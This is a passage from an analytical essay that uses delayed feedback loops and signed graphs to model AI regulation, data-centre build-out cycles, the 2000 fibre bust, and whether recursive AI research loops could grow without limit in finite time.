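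If the gap shrinks smoothly at a rate s, it was e^(sτ) times as large τ years ago, so the correction is stronger by that factor than it would be without the delay. Therefore s = w × e^(sτ), or w = s × e^(−sτ). Since s × e^(−sτ) is never more than 1/(eτ), the gap cannot close smoothly once w × τ exceeds 1/e, which is the lower limit.

*Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) derives the upper limit while modelling how roots swing from side to side. At the limit, the swings neither grow nor shrink. A steady swing falls fastest a quarter of a cycle after its peak, so the delay must be a quarter of a cycle. The fastest fall is 2π/(4τ) times the height of the swing and must also equal w times that height, so w × τ = π/2. A two-year delay at the limit would produce an eight-year cycle.

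### Slow laws

A slow response doesn't always cause widening swings. If restriction starts to respond at once and builds up gradually, as it does in the AI graph, the loop can overshoot but always settles. Haskovec cites a result that implies overshooting begins when w times the average delay exceeds 1/4. Many laws, however, go through several stages, such as a bill, detailed rules and then inspections. Each gradual stage adds a link to the loop, and a loop of three or more links can become unstable. If the stages are equally long and capability growth doesn't damp itself, the limits are:

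| Stages in the response | Swings widen if w × average total delay exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | no limit |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.8 |
| fixed wait, then full effect | 1.57 |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force 40 months later, in August 2024. The Act shows how long a major law can take, though it wasn't an attempt to control the pace of AI. With a fixed delay of 40 months, swings widen if w is above 0.47 a year. In 2026, the US government imposed export controls only about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. With that delay, swings widen only if w is above 9.4 a year. Nobody has measured w for AI regulation, so we can't say whether swings would widen under either government.

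Whether a delay destabilises capability growth also depends on growth's contested effect on itself. If growth damps itself more strongly than the delayed rules correct it, no delay can destabilise it. If growth instead amplifies itself, so that any excess would grow at a rate s without regulation, restriction can stabilise it only if w is greater than s and the delay is shorter than 1/s. With s at 1 a year and a six-month delay, w must be between 1 and about 2.5. Weaker rules let growth keep accelerating, and stronger ones make it oscillate more and more widely. With a delay of a year or more, no value of w stabilises growth.

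This limit is strict when AI moves fast. If an excess in growth would otherwise double every three months, rules that take effect more than 4.3 months late can't stabilise it, however severe they are. Preparing rules in advance, as Chan and colleagues propose, might therefore achieve more than making them tougher.

### Data centres and the telecoms boom

The same equation can describe a shortage of computing capacity. Suppose customers need 10 gigawatts more than data centres can supply. Each year, builders start enough new capacity to cover the current shortage, but it takes two years to open. If they ignore what is already under construction, the shortage becomes a surplus of 15 gigawatts after three years and a shortage of 21 gigawatts before the end of the seventh year. In a growing market, demand can catch up with a surplus without any data centres closing. The swings couldn't widen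 forever, because construction can't fall below zero.

Builders could avoid the swings by subtracting capacity under construction from the shortage before they order more. This is easy for a single company but hard for an industry, because rivals keep some plans secret and announce others that they will never carry out. Such announcements seem likely where the planned data centres need far more power than the grid can supply.

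American telecoms companies went through a cycle of this kind around 2000. In the late 1990s, they laid fibre-optic cable across the country, encouraged by a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Traffic was only about doubling each year, while the claim implied more than twelvefold annual growth. Several companies built along the same routes, each hoping to win the same customers. Most of the fibre was unused when two of the largest builders, Global Crossing and WorldCom, filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

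Delay was only part of the cause, since the forecasts were wrong from the start and WorldCom had also committed accounting fraud. But because networks took time to build, companies had committed their money before they could see the surplus. A surplus of AI chips would disappear sooner than a surplus of fibre, but owners would recover less of their money, because chips become outdated within years while fibre stays useful for decades.

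### Why a loop that takes time can't reach infinity

A delay in a reinforcing loop limits how explosive growth can become. AI developers improve their models in rounds, using each model to help build the next. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*. If the generation time is fixed, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so capability is still finite on that date.

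For example, suppose capability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of its current level. It then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If each round takes three months, the five rounds take 15 months. Growth is faster than any exponential, but capability never becomes infinite. In the usual continuous equation, the same improvement feeds back instantly, and capability becomes infinite after three months, when it has only doubled in the step-by-step version.

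Infinity becomes possible again if the rounds get shorter. Ord proves that capability becomes infinite in finite time exactly when two conditions hold:

- The rounds shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to an unlimited total. Ord calls this the *boundlessness condition*.

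Solomonoff's AI researchers, whose computers double in speed each round, meet both conditions. If each round instead added half as much as the one before, even infinitely many rounds would add no more than twice the first gain.

Ord gives two examples to show how sharp the boundary is. We can put numbers on them by assuming that capability starts at 1 and the first round takes a month.

| | Length of round n | Effect of round n on capability A | Infinite in finite time? | Capability along the way |
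|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1/n months | multiplies A by 2^A | no | a 620-digit number after about 2 months |
| Example 2 | 1/n^1.01 months | adds 1/n | yes, after about 101 months | about 70 after 50 months |

Example 1 fails the Zeno condition because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Example 2 barely meets both conditions. But people living through them would find Example 1 far more dramatic.

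So the theorem is little reassurance about safety, and Ord doesn't claim it is. Even if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers make in a decade. Governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

Ord considers it very unlikely that developers can make generation times arbitrarily short, and describes what might happen if they reach a minimum. Growth starts as exponential at the human pace. It then accelerates as AI shortens the generations, becomes a much faster exponential once they can't get any shorter, and levels off as AI approaches some limit on capability. Someone who measured growth only while it was accelerating couldn't tell how the acceleration would end.

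Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much training time slows a software feedback loop. Its best guess is that, once AI does all the research, software must double in quality about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Training must also become twice as fast, which requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

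The delay is larger if training is still slow when AI takes over the research. In one of Forethought's simple models, software reaches infinity in about five months without retraining. With retraining, it takes about 16 months if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about 10 months if it lasts 30 days. These models assume that training times can keep shrinking, which Ord doubts. Both accounts allow for rapid acceleration before training reaches its minimum length, and they disagree mainly about how the acceleration ends.

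Limited training data could also lengthen the rounds. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI above human level would have to create better data than people ever have, and that this would slow the loop but not stop it.

### Loops that run at different speeds

According to Ord, the loops that improve AI take anywhere from seconds to decades. An AI agent can rewrite the program that controls it in seconds, pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly, because they change only a small part of what makes AI good at research.

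A software loop that takes months could still finish before slower loops have much effect. The 16-month acceleration in Forethought's model would be over in less than half the time the AI Act took to go from proposal to law. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns more generally that the world would have to handle such changes far faster than human institutions are designed to. New chip factories would also come too late, so software progress would have to rely mostly on chips that already exist or are on order.

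When loops differ this much in speed, the early and final effects of a push can have opposite signs. Suppose a breakthrough makes capability grow one point faster for good. Revenue growth rises by one point within months. Faster progress also leads to limits on AI sales, which build up gradually with an average delay of three years and eventually take 1.5 points off revenue growth. If we ignore the effects of revenue on investment, the result is:

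| Time since the breakthrough | Change in revenue growth |
|---|---|
| 6 months | +0.8 points |
| 1 year | +0.6 points |
| 3 years | about 0 |
| 5 years | −0.2 points |
| Eventually | −0.5 points |

The response table describes only the last row. Adding a negative arrow from restriction to revenue makes its entry for this effect a question mark, because the two paths have opposite signs. The early direction is easier to predict. When every link acts gradually, a variable first moves in the direction given by the path with the fewest links. The direct path from capability to revenue is positive and has one link, fewer than the two in the negative path through restriction, so revenue growth rises first, though the signs don't show how long the rise lasts.

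One remedy is to draw separate graphs for the short and long run. In the short-run graph, chips and laws stay fixed while software changes. In the long-run graph, software has already settled and the slower variables change. The long-run graph is useful only if software settles. If the short-run graph is unstable, the economy may never get near the equilibrium that the long-run graph describes.

### Pushes that are large or keep changing

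The response table is strictly valid only for tiny pushes, because it treats every curve as a straight line. Justus points out that a plus sign then also means that each additional unit of the cause adds the same amount to the effect. Further from the equilibrium, an additional unit may add less, or even reduce the effect.

A company's heavy spending on data centres may at first raise investors' confidence by convincing them that it expects strong demand, but they may start to worry about repayment as its debts grow. In an invented example, confidence equals 4x − x², where x is the company's spending.

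| Spending (x) | Confidence | Effect of slightly more spending | Loop between spending and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | plus | reinforcing |
| 2 | 4 | none | none |
| 3 | 3 | minus | balancing |
| 4 | 0 | minus | balancing |

At a spending level of 1, each extra unit seems to add two units of confidence. Extrapolating in a straight line gives a gain of four units if spending triples, but tripling it actually adds none, and quadrupling it removes three. Past the peak in confidence, more borrowing makes investors less willing to lend, so the loop restrains spending. If investors learn about a company's debts only after a delay, this new balancing loop could also overshoot.

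The worries about financing that contributed to November's fall in AI shares could reflect such a reversal or simply a loss of faith in future revenue. Nobody has shown how much debt it would take to reverse the sign.

We can sometimes predict the direction of a large push's effect by dividing the push into small steps. This works if the push only grows, the economy would settle after each step, and no link changes sign along the way. An entry with a definite sign then gives the same direction at every step, so the total change has that direction too, however large the push. The size of the change can still be very different from a linear prediction, and an entry with a question mark can change direction partway.

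Pushes that rise and fall are harder to analyze. According to Justus, Flake extended loop analysis to some of them in 1980, but the extension requires knowing the push's exact mathematical form. For example, suppose political pressure on AI varies smoothly over a four-year election cycle, and rules correct growth at a rate of 1 a year. A lasting push of one unit would shift growth by one unit. If the rules respond without delay, a push that varies between plus one and minus one moves growth by only 0.54 units in each direction, because the push reverses before growth can fully respond. With a one-year delay, growth moves by 1.75 units in each direction.

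The delay also makes the timing misleading. Growth lags a quarter of a cycle behind the push, so it is at its normal rate when the push is strongest. A year-by-year comparison of the two would show no correlation, even though the push causes all of the variation in growth.

### Other links that could reverse

The effect of better AI on revenue could also change sign. If customers eventually have all the AI they can use, further price cuts would reduce revenue, and the investment loop would become balancing.

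The effect of regulation on revenue could change from positive to negative as the rules get stricter. A few basic safety rules might raise revenue by building trust, while much stricter rules would keep useful products off the market. People who disagree about whether regulation helps or harms the industry might have different amounts of regulation in mind.

The effect of capability growth on itself could change sign more than once. In the kind of growth spurt that Cunningham and colleagues describe, it would change from negative to positive and later back to negative, even if AI always helped research and new ideas always got harder to find.

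### A separate graph for each regime

We can still use signed graphs when a link changes sign by drawing a separate graph for each *regime*, a range of conditions over which every link keeps its sign. In the debt example, the link from spending to confidence would be positive in one graph and negative in the other. The stability tests and response tables apply to each graph separately, if its equilibrium lies within its regime and the push is small enough to keep the economy in that regime.

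Some conclusions hold across regimes. If none of the graphs contains a reinforcing loop, Thomas's first rule allows at most one equilibrium, apart from the borderline cases mentioned earlier. If a response has the same definite sign in every graph, its direction is predictable even when a push gradually moves the economy from one regime to another, provided the economy stays stable along the way.

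Conclusions about stability are less reliable, because a system that would settle if it stayed in any one regime might have growing swings when it switches back and forth between them. The graphs also don't show where one regime ends and the next begins. In the debt example, that depends on how much a company can borrow before investors lose confidence, and signed graphs don't record amounts.
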